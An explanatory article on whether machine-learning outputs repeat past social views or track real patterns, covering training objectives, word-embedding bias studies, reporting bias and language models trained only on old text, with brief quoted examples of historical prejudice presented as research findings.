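# Whether machine-learning outputs repeat past social views or track real patterns

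## What does it mean for a model to repeat a past view?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Engineers take a large set of records and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit the records, instead of writing every rule by hand. The adjusted program is called a model. Banks use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. Chatbots that answer questions and draft letters run on language models, which produce text.

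People made nearly all of these records, many of them when accepted views about women, Black people, immigrants and other groups were different. This makes a model's output about a group hard to interpret. A low loan score, or a story in which the engineer is a man, may reflect the world as it is, the world as it was decades ago, or something people used to believe, whether or not it was ever true. The output can look the same in all three cases, so the place to start is what a model learns from.

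### Learning from a record

The simpler kind of model is a predictor. In the usual setup, described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), each past case has features X, such as a person's income and debts, and a label Y, the answer the model should learn to give. In lending, Y is whether the person repaid. Training looks for a function f whose prediction f(X) is close to Y across the past cases. The lender then applies f to new applicants, whose Y nobody knows yet. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls this step a "leap of faith" because it assumes that unknown outcomes will follow the patterns in the past cases.

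Testing is a limited check on that assumption. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, describe a team with records of 1,000 people. The team fits its loan model on 600 of them, uses 100 to choose between versions, and keeps 300 for a final test. All of these records come from the same source. If the bank's staff recorded some repayments wrongly, the same kind of mistake will appear in both the 600 and the 300, and the test will count the model as correct when it reproduces the mistake. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, therefore distinguish between the model, the data and the real system. The usual tests compare the model only with the data.

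A language model learns in much the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. At every point in a text, the words so far are the features and the next word is the label. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) Training minimizes the average of −log P(next word | words so far) over all positions in the text, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains. This works as a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the word that came next.

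Take an example in which every figure is invented. Women were 2% of engineers in 1960 and are 16% of engineers now. A language model learns from a body of text in which 5% of the engineers mentioned are women. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that "The engineer said that ..." can continue only with "she" or "he", and that "she" follows in 5% of cases. If the model gives "she" the probability q, its average penalty is

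−0.05 log q − 0.95 log(1 − q).

This penalty is smallest when q is 0.05, where it is about 0.199 (using natural logarithms). It is 0.215 at q = 0.02, the true share in 1960, and 0.257 at q = 0.16, the true share today. So a model that started with the correct present figure would have a higher penalty than one with the text's figure, and training would push its estimate down to 5%. The same applies to a loan predictor. If the file records that 70 of 100 similar applicants repaid, the penalty is lowest at 70%, whatever those people really did.

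In this sense, both kinds of model learn the record and not the world. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the training formula refers to the world, and a high probability means "typical, not correct". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of base models, which are language models that have had only their initial training on text. These models tend to match the frequencies in their training text and can copy its errors. The match is looser for rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, theory predicts that a base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. A pattern about engineers, repeated thousands of times, is much easier to learn than a birthday mentioned once.

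Once the model has assigned probabilities to the possible next words, the program still has to choose one. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, "she" appears in one sentence out of twenty. If it always takes the most likely word, "she" never appears. Many systems do something in between. Aboulalaâ reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek recommends a "temperature" of 0.6, which makes likely words even more likely, together with a cut-off that keeps only the top words that together reach 95% of the probability. The temperature alone would reduce "she" from 5% to about 0.7%. The cut-off would then remove it, because "he" passes 95% by itself. "She" would therefore be missing from the output even though it appears one time in twenty in the text and the model's learned probabilities haven't changed.

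### Four things an output can match

Suppose the program draws words in the plain way and writes "she" 5% of the time. Whether that is right depends on the target, meaning what the output is supposed to match. There are at least four possible targets. For simplicity, the table assumes the text dates from 1960.

| Target | Figure in the invented example | Does 5% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 16% of engineers are women | No, it is less than a third of the true share |
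| Facts when the text was written | 2% of engineers were women | No, it is more than double |
| Beliefs when the text was written | None given | Unknown |
| Habits of writing | 5% of engineers mentioned are women | Yes |

The row on beliefs stays open because counting engineers, or mentions of engineers, gives no direct evidence of what people thought. That would take something like a survey from 1960. Even then, some beliefs are numerical ("about one engineer in twenty is a woman") and others are not ("engineering is no job for a woman"). A writer at the time could have known that women engineers were rare and written about them for that reason. Researchers call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". A version of the last row also applies to a predictor, which can match how officials used to decide instead of what the applicants would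 have done.

We can also know that a model matches its text exactly without knowing much about how the text came to be that way. Three different histories would all give 5%. The text could all be from 1960, with writers mentioning women engineers more often than their numbers warranted. It could all be recent, with writers mentioning them far too rarely. Or it could mix the two periods. If 79% of the mentions date from 1960 and 21% from now, and every writer reports the proportions of their time accurately, the average is again about 5%. In that case nobody wrote anything misleading, but the model's figure was true in neither year. Newer text would fix the error that comes from mixing periods, but not the one that comes from writers leaving women out.

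An output can also match neither the record nor the present facts. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a language model whose makers publish its training text and intermediate versions. They compared the base model with the versions after each of three stages of post-training, the later training in which examples and feedback shape how a model answers. They prompted each version to write short life stories about workers, giving an occupation and a level of education but no gender. Another model classified the 9,600 characters as male, female or neither. Compared with American labour figures for 2025, the stories had too many women in all but the most heavily male occupations. Every stage raised the odds of a female character, to 2.31, then 2.77, then 3.14 times those of the base model.

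The text used in the first of these stages does not explain the rise. Female words outnumber male ones in it by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men. However, the researchers picked some of the 15 occupations because the base model already made them female, although a wider check of 84 job titles found the same excess in almost all of them. They also audited only the first stage's text, so the source of the later increases remains unknown. Still, the result rules out the idea that a model's output always copies its training text.

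### Accurate, explained, acceptable

For the invented engineers, the odds of "she" start at 5 to 95. Multiplying them by the last of those odds ratios, 3.14, raises the share of "she" to about 14%, close to the true 16%. The output would then be roughly accurate, even though the model had received no new information about engineers.

Whether an output is accurate and why the model produced it are separate questions. Accuracy can be judged by comparing the output with a chosen target, but finding the cause requires examining the training text, the labels, how the program picks words and the later training. An answer can be wrong because the model faithfully copied facts that are now out of date, or right because of an adjustment that had nothing to do with facts.

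Whether the output is acceptable is a further question. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that a model may accurately reproduce an association that was common in the past and is nonetheless harmful. He argues that any charge of bias raises the question "relative to what standard?", and the possible standards include equal treatment, proportional numbers, need, and repair for past wrongs. Measurement cannot determine which standard to use. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, makes a related distinction between where a bias is located and who is morally or legally responsible for it.

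A case from image search shows that whether an output is accurate and whether it is acceptable are separate questions. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. They do not think the data can settle this, and would leave the judgment to the people with a stake in the result, including those it might harm. Google had already changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. This made the results less accurate as a count of chief executives, but people can accept the 5% figure and still disagree about whether the change was right. Much also depends on what the output is for. Someone writing a novel set in 1960 may want the proportions of 1960, while someone drafting a letter to an engineer they have never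 met does not need a percentage at all.

### When past treatment made the pattern real

A model can often repeat an old view and track a real pattern at the same time. To extend the invented example, suppose that until 1975 most engineering schools turned women away because the teachers thought them unfit for the work. That would partly explain why only 16% of engineers today are women. A model that wrote "she" 16% of the time would match the present facts, and the old belief would still be among the causes of its output.

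The usual name for this is historical bias. Suresh and Guttag say it arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", when the world as it is or was leads to a model with harmful results. Their earlier version defines it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values that a model ought to carry. Both definitions include a moral judgment. Removing that judgment helps keep the questions separate. Historical bias is then a pattern that past unequal treatment or prejudice produced and that the data record accurately. This definition leaves open whether a model may use the pattern.

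Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, draw a similar distinction between two kinds of "biased data". Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. It can come from sampling, when the data leave out some of the people the model will apply to, or from measurement. Immigrant communities, for instance, have often borrowed informally, so a file that counts only bank loans understates how much their members have repaid. Societal bias may remain even when the data are representative and accurate, because they can still record objectionable social arrangements. If crime could be measured perfectly, without relying on arrests, the data would have no statistical bias but would still have societal bias, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because crime rates reflect how a society is arranged, including what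 it defines as a crime.

Because statistical bias is measured against the world "as it currently is", a dataset can become biased without any change to its entries. A perfect census of engineers from 1960 had no statistical bias in 1960, but it has a great deal if it is used to describe the profession today. New data would correct that fault. An up-to-date record of an unjust situation has a different fault, which new data would not correct because they would accurately reproduce the injustice.

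Saying that "the data are biased" settles little. A prominent machine-learning researcher set off a heated dispute with a remark like this, and Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase mainly because it treats data as a finished thing, separate from the process that produced them. They imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had too few. The other builds a model to rate job candidates, using scores that people gave to earlier applicants, and finds that it rates women low. He also adds more women, but the model doesn't improve. His scores are a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. They record the raters' opinions rather than the candidates' real ability, so adding more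 women only adds more opinions from the same raters. Both colleagues could say that their data were biased, but that wouldn't tell either of them how to fix the model.

The opposite reply, "it is only statistics", is partly true, since the training formula contains no dislike of anyone. But it matters what the statistics describe. In the engineer example, the 5% describes a body of text, and a person asking about engineers wants to know about the engineers themselves. The reply also does not settle the mixed case, in which the statistic is right. Mitchell and colleagues note that models reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns predict. Suppose that banks refused loans in a district for decades out of prejudice, so that families there built up few savings and now fall behind on payments more often. Their address does help to predict default, and training will use it as readily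 as income. A bank that turns those families down today may have an accurate score for each of them, but accurate scores do not by themselves make the refusals fair.

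## Do the word associations of an era match its facts or its beliefs?

One row of the table of invented engineers is still open, because a count of mentions does not show what people believed. Old books and newspapers also record which adjectives writers chose and which words they used together far more often than others. Researchers summarize these habits with word embeddings, which are much simpler models than chatbots, and can then compare the results with census tables for the facts of a period and old surveys for its beliefs.

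### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. *Speciesism in everyday language*, a study that uses embeddings, explains one way to find the numbers. A program guesses a hidden word from its neighbours, such as "knife" in "please put the knife on the table". Training adjusts the vectors to improve the guesses across a large body of text. "Knife" and "fork" fit many of the same gaps, so their vectors end up close together.

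A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors often have about 300 entries, but two are enough for an example. Let "he" be (1, 0), "she" be (0, 1) and "engineer" be (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so "engineer" has a similarity of 0.8 to "he" and 0.6 to "she". The difference, 0.2, measures how far the word leans male.

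Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned such differences into the Word Embedding Association Test. It compares two sets of words, X and Y, using two reference sets, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B),

and the effect size is

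d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose A contains only "he" and B only "she". X holds two jobs and Y holds two others, with these invented vectors:

| Word | Set | Vector | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| mechanic | X | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
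| nurse | Y | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| librarian | Y | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The means are 0.44 and −0.44 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so the effect size d is about 1.76, near its upper limit of 2. But d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be large even when the gap between them is small. If all four associations were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.76.

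To see whether chance could explain the result, the test divides the words of X and Y into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. With two words in each set, there are only six groupings, so even a perfect separation has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 groupings, and that probability falls to one in 12,870.

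### Prejudice and labour statistics from the same vectors

Psychologists measure associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times participants as they pair concepts. Most people respond faster when flowers go with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan and colleagues took eight published findings from this test and ran the same comparisons on GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. All eight came out in the same direction as in people. Five of them are shown here as effect sizes:

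| Comparison | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American or African American names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young or old people's names with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male or female names with career words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts with male words | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The two columns agree in direction, but their magnitudes are not comparable because one describes variation among people's response times and the other describes variation among words. The researchers also chose tests of widely shared attitudes, so matching all eight does not show that web text would reproduce every attitude.

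They then tested whether the same vectors also match facts. For 50 occupations, they compared each word's association with female terms with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For first names that both sexes use, a similar comparison with 1990 census figures gave a correlation of 0.84.

The same method, applied to the same text, finds both a preference for European American names and gender associations for occupations that match labour statistics fairly well. Caliskan and colleagues accept this, and write that some of the associations are "simply veridical", meaning true. But we can't tell from a score which associations are true, because "nurse" lies near "she" for the same reason that some names lie near "unpleasant": writers used the words in similar surroundings. We can look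 up how many nurses are women, but there are no comparable data on how unpleasant the people with a given name are. The method's success with occupations therefore gives no reason to treat the association with names as a fact.

Even for occupations, a correlation of 0.90 can't rule out exaggeration, where the embedding makes a real difference too large, or lag, where it matches the facts of an earlier year. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the figure would be the same if the embedding doubled every gap between jobs. It would also be the same if the vectors reflected the workforce of 1990 and women's share of every job had since risen by ten percentage points.

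### A century of text, decade by decade

Using a separate embedding for each period helps with the problem of dates. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used nine, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained them on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, a collection balanced between genres. The paper scored each occupation by comparing its distance from the average of the female words with its distance from the average of the male words.

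In every decade the scores were related to women's share of the jobs in the census, though sometimes loosely. In the weakest decade, a straight line accounted for only 12.3% of the variation (r² = 0.123), compared with 49.9% for a modern embedding trained on Google News. A single line for the whole century fit nearly as well as one adjusted for each decade (r² of 0.236 against 0.298), so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women whichever decade the text came from. As women entered more occupations after 1950, the average score shifted toward women.

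However, the census does not explain all of the associations in the historical text. In each decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were more closely associated with male words than with female ones. This could reflect prejudice or a habit of writing more about the men in those jobs.

Evidence on beliefs is scarcer. American surveys from 1977 and 1990 asked people how strongly they associated adjectives with men or women, and the embeddings of those decades match the answers, "although noisily". For ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues used a series of surveys at Princeton University in which students chose the traits they thought typical of ten groups. The students' views of Chinese people in 1933, 1951 and 1969 accounted for about 15% of the variation in the embedding scores. Changes in their views between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the changes in the scores.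 The result for changes is better evidence because it cancels out any fixed peculiarity of a word, but it rests on 15 traits at most, and Princeton students were not a representative sample of the country.

### Where facts and beliefs part

Beliefs about jobs mostly match the facts. Nearly everyone thinks of nurses as women, and most nurses are women. To tell whether an embedding matches the beliefs or the facts, we need to look at jobs where the two differ.

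Garg and colleagues used ratings from American online workers of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. In the Google News embedding, these ratings alone accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the occupations' gender scores, and women's actual share of each occupation alone accounted for 45.2%. The researchers then used the actual share to predict the embedding score and, separately, the rating. The errors in the two predictions correlated at 0.811, so when people rate a job as more feminine than its share of women predicts, its embedding score is usually more feminine than predicted too.

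In an earlier version of their work, from 2017, Garg and colleagues put the ratings and the actual shares into one regression. The ratings still predicted the scores, and the actual shares added no detectable predictive power. The researchers concluded that the embedding reflects human stereotypes more closely than it reflects who does the work.

I would accept that conclusion for present-day news, with some doubt about its strength.

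The comparison introduces more error into the census figures than into the ratings, because the researchers matched census categories to single words by hand and compared 2015 shares with news from a range of years. In a joint regression, the less accurately measured variable tends to show a weaker effect even if both matter equally. The raters had also grown up reading the same sort of text that trained the embedding. The test covers only modern text, since nobody collected such ratings in 1920.

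For many adjectives, there is no fact to compare the associations with. In 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames, relative to White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990, they included "passive", "sensitive" and "inhibited". The early list shows what authors wrote and, very probably, what many of them thought. The associations shifted most in the 1960s, when a new law opened the United States to more Asian immigration, and again in the 1980s.

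Word associations for women changed more from the 1960s to the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other two neighbouring decades. Words for competence, such as "logical", gradually became more associated with women after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. The timing fits the history, but Garg and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, and it does not establish what caused the shifts.

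### New traits, similar judgments

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied text going back to 1800, using embeddings trained on 850 billion words from Google Books. They covered 14 groups, including men, women, the old, the poor, and Black, Irish and Asian people. They ranked about 600 traits by how much closer each was to one group than to a comparison group, rather than choosing a few traits in advance.

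On average, only about a third of a group's top ten traits were still in the top ten a decade later, but how favourable those traits were changed much less. For nine of the 14 groups, the average rating of the top ten, on a scale from very negative to very positive, showed no significant trend over two centuries. Among the traits closest to Black people, for example, "lonely" ranked high in 1800 and "untidy" in 1950, both negative. Only the traits associated with the poor became clearly less negative, while those associated with four groups, including Asian people and Native Americans, became less favourable.

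In the Princeton surveys, by contrast, the share of students who called Black Americans lazy fell from 75% in 1933 to 11% by the 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people in surveys hide views that have become embarrassing, and that books might reveal those views. But they also list reasons why books could make old attitudes look more durable than they were. Manuscripts take time to reach print, publishers reissue old titles, and a history book from 1980 may describe what people thought of women in 1800. Surveys may therefore overstate the change and books understate it. The trait ratings also come from people today, and a test on only 20 decades can easily miss a slow trend.

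This matters for any model trained on books, because recent books can still carry older attitudes. Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century* describes later work by Charlesworth that added newspaper and web text and also found older messages persisting beneath surface changes.

### What people bother to write down

Reporting bias makes it harder to read an embedding as a record of either facts or beliefs. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated this bias with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Phrases such as "her eyes" and "my eye" occur about 18 million times, while the same phrases with "spleen" occur only 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has a spleen.

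In their figures for accidents, the text contains 603,933 mentions of plane crashes and 269,158 of motorcycle crashes. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. That makes about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough because the mentions come from other years and countries too, but no plausible correction would remove a gap of more than two thousand to one.

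According to Gordon and Van Durme, the gap arises because people leave out what the listener already knows and pass on what they find interesting or important. We say "a man with one leg" and almost never "a man with two legs". What people mention also varies with genre, so a sports page and a business page misrepresent the world in different ways.

With social groups, this can skew a count in either direction. A writer who assumes that engineers are men may write "woman engineer" for a woman and plain "engineer" for a man. Someone who counted only such labels would conclude that most engineers are women. Pronouns are different, because English writers usually need "he" or "she" to refer back to a person, whether or not the person's sex is remarkable. That may be one reason gender associations match job statistics much better than mentions of crashes match actual crashes. Pronoun counts still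 depend on which engineers people write about, and a pronoun near "engineer" may refer to somebody else. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which puts a male word near "doctor" without indicating the doctor's sex.

Beliefs can go unreported as well. If everyone in a town in 1900 took it for granted that women could not be engineers, few people would have had a reason to write it down. The belief might have appeared in print mostly after somebody began to challenge it. A weak association in old text is therefore poor evidence that a belief was weak.

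### South African news after apartheid

The same difficulty arises in South Africa, where past unequal treatment still shapes the facts. Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2025), in *The news in black and white*, trained embeddings on articles about Covid-19 vaccination from 76 South African news sources. They found consistent racial bias in coverage of social and economic matters. The results for health were weaker and mixed, and probably depended on the particular collection of articles.

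Apartheid ended in 1994, but Black South Africans remain much poorer on average than White South Africans. An association between "Black" and poverty could come from accurate reporting on this inequality, from prejudice in newsrooms, or from both. In the first case it would be historical bias, a real pattern with an unjust origin. The researchers checked their findings against human ratings, among other methods. Agreement with those ratings is evidence that the associations match what people think, but testing them against the facts would require figures on income or employment.

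A follow-up, *Tracing Bias to Its Sources*, used 27,140 articles to compare 39 outlets. The social and economic result appeared again and correlated strongly with the judgments of South Africans. Business and finance outlets were closest to the vocabulary of White stereotypes, while community newspapers, metropolitan papers and government media were closest to the vocabulary of Black stereotypes. Part of this may reflect subject matter. If the White vocabulary is full of words about wealth, a financial newspaper will score high on it whatever its journalists think about race.

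### How far the scores can be trusted

The follow-up trained ten embeddings on different samples of the articles, a sensible precaution because a single embedding of a small collection can reflect chance. The risk is greater with old text. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) studied Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to 1870. Scanning software had misread many words, turning the old long "s" into "f", so that a "simple flock" became a "fimple flock". The researchers trained each version of their embedding five times and checked whether words kept the same neighbours. The versions that coped best with the old, damaged text were not the most stable. The researchers left out the years before 1751, for which they had fewer than ten newspapers.

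Results also depend on which words researchers choose. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) discusses whether a score is still significant after accounting for other word lists that researchers might have chosen. Garg and colleagues repeated their analyses with different lists and got similar results. However, their method relied on surnames, so it could not cover Black Americans, who share too many surnames with White Americans. Borenstein and colleagues had no list of common non-white names from the period, so they compared the names of African and Caribbean countries with those of European ones, which may measure attitudes to places as much as to people.

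Another weakness is that these embeddings give each word a single vector for all its meanings. In the books that Charlesworth and colleagues studied, "patient" became one of the traits most closely associated with fat people in the 20th century. They think this probably came from writing about medical patients rather than from praise. Negation causes a similar problem, because "men are not kind" still places "men" near "kind".

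It is also unclear what a score implies for a system that uses the embedding. Caliskan and colleagues point to online translation programs that reproduce some of the associations they measured, but write only that prejudiced outcomes "may result" when a program sorts job applications. Such a program also learns from the labels in its own training data. It might rely heavily on the difference between male and female words or make little use of it, and the effect size d does not distinguish between these cases. The connection is even less direct for the models behind current chatbots, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Post-training can then change what they write, as it did when OLMo 3 filled its life stories with women. Finding out how such a system treats people requires testing its outputs directly.

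## What do models trained only on old text say?

A period model, also called a "vintage" or "historical" language model, is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Unlike the decade-by-decade embeddings, which only score how closely old books link two words, it can answer questions. Researchers can therefore run something close to an experiment by training two models of the same design, one on old text and one on new, and giving both the same prompts. If nothing else differs, any gap between their answers comes from the era of the text.

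### One design, two bodies of text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, one of the largest period models. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

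They also trained a second model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computing. They publish the models under the name talkie-lm and offer this one for "controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models".

The control is imperfect because the two collections also differ greatly in subject matter, as talkie-lm warns in its instructions for users. The old text also has more errors, because all of it had to be transcribed from paper. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. So if talkie wrote something cruder about women than its twin did, the cause could be the attitudes of 1930, the share of court decisions in the text, or a lack of ability.

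As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of social bias on the pair. An easy first test would be to give both models the sentence about the engineer and compare the share of "she" with the censuses of 1930 and today.

The closest evidence comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well the two models fit the period. It used 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and checked whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several false or anachronistic ones. When filling gaps in old passages, talkie picked the authentic answer 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. The era of the training text clearly affects the models' answers, but these questions do not measure prejudice.

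Two other projects use earlier or multiple cutoffs. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that text comes from digitized books in Harvard's libraries, so it contains far less journalism than talkie's. They tested the model's command of language and its ignorance of later events. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models within such a family could eventually be a better experiment than comparing talkie with its twin, because the training texts for neighbouring cutoffs should differ less in subject matter and print quality.

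### Prejudice in old Polish print

More detailed evidence about groups comes from much smaller models. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three of them on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. The largest has 349 million parameters, less than 3% as many as talkie. These are base models, so they can only continue a text.

Kocur prompted the two larger models with a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". (Galicia was then a province of Austria-Hungary.) The middle-sized model continued with a hostile stereotype common in print at the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model produced what looks like a statistical report. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there at 82,000. These figures contradict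 each other, so at least one is invented. A period model's statistics are therefore poor evidence about the period, even when its style is right.

That prompt is likely to produce hostile text, so Kocur also used openings from documents that named no group and collected 2,577 continuations from the largest model. Of these, 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320, in random order, and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests a rate of about 9% among the mentions, or slightly more than 1% among all the neutral continuations. The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only three cases, and the upper end of its 95% interval is seven times the lower end. A low rate also doesn't show that the old press was mild, since much of what a newspaper prints has nothing to do with any group. For example, the model continued "We are informed from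 Warsaw that" with a birth notice.

Having language models judge more of the continuations did not help, because the models disagreed widely. Kocur gave five current models the same written definition of prejudice and 301 of the continuations. The strictest model judged 39.9% of them prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3%. One likely reason for the trouble, according to *HALTT* (2026), a project on the history of hateful vocabulary, is that modern models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been insults, even if they used to be neutral. The project's researchers decided not to let a model judge old usage on its own, partly for this reason and partly because of the cost.

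Other period models come with warnings about the views they reproduce, but no measurements of how often those views appear. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a model of 983 million parameters trained on 12,262 Classical Chinese books that Liu selected as written before 1840. Liu cautions that the model reproduces its sources' outlook, including views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. Talkie's developers give a similar warning. Both warnings are believable given the training texts, but neither establishes how closely the models' output matches the views of the time.

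### Moral verdicts and old polls

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of a period model, talkie, with survey results on twelve disputed moral questions. Eight questions came from Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as one about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. They had talkie complete each sentence more than 25 times with a verdict and then a reason, and generally recorded the most common side as its answer.

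Talkie's answers described the death penalty for murder and the spanking of a misbehaving child as "justifiable". They described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". GPT-5.5, the modern model in the study, gave the opposite answer on ten of the twelve questions.

The researchers then compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available poll results for the eight Gallup questions. The two agreed in direction on five. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The abortion question is a doubtful comparison because the 1962 poll asked about a particular case, while the sentence talkie judged was general. Without that question, the score is five out of seven, which guessing would match or exceed 23% of the time. These results are very weak evidence that talkie matches public opinion, and they aren't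 strong evidence that it doesn't.

The polls were also taken after talkie's cutoff. Gallup began in 1935, and some of the questions date from the 1950s and 1960s. A mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents the views of 1930, that public opinion had changed by the time of the poll, or that the people who wrote for print had never agreed with the public. Comparing only the direction of opinion is also crude, since a model that approves every time would count as agreeing with a poll that found 55% in favour. Yakura and colleagues accept these limits and treat the result as evidence about the model's "voice" rather than a test against the opinion of its era.

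In their main experiment, 240 participants talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who talked to talkie came away with a lower estimate of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. This shows that talkie can change someone's view of the past, but not whether the new view is more accurate.

### Later text gets in

All of this assumes that the model has learned only from its own period. That assumption is shaky because later information can get in despite the cutoff, a problem called leakage. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version still produces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms. Later material gets in through wrongly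 dated documents and through the introductions and footnotes that modern editors add to old books. Newer AI transcription software also sometimes inserts modern facts into the pages it copies.

The Chinese case shows how badly a cutoff can fail. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, counted as the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting collection contained twentieth-century material but very little from the two centuries before 1840. Liu rebuilt it, then searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used. The search found, among other things, a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor and at least four whole books that probably date from after 1840.

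Researchers can also look for leakage in the model itself by measuring how improbable it finds later words. The usual measure is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes).

This measure is the training penalty from the engineer example, in different units and averaged over the length of the text. Each extra bit halves the probability the model gives to each byte. Kocur applied it to 14 terms from the period, such as the Polish words for "telegraph" and "governess", and 14 later terms, such as "television" and "smartphone". Bielik and papuGaPT2 are modern Polish models.

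| Model | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million parameters | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The reversal is good evidence that the Polish cutoff works, because a generally weaker model would do worse on both sets. Kocur still estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training text dates from after 1918. The largest model continued a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall by giving the year as 1896 and describing a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

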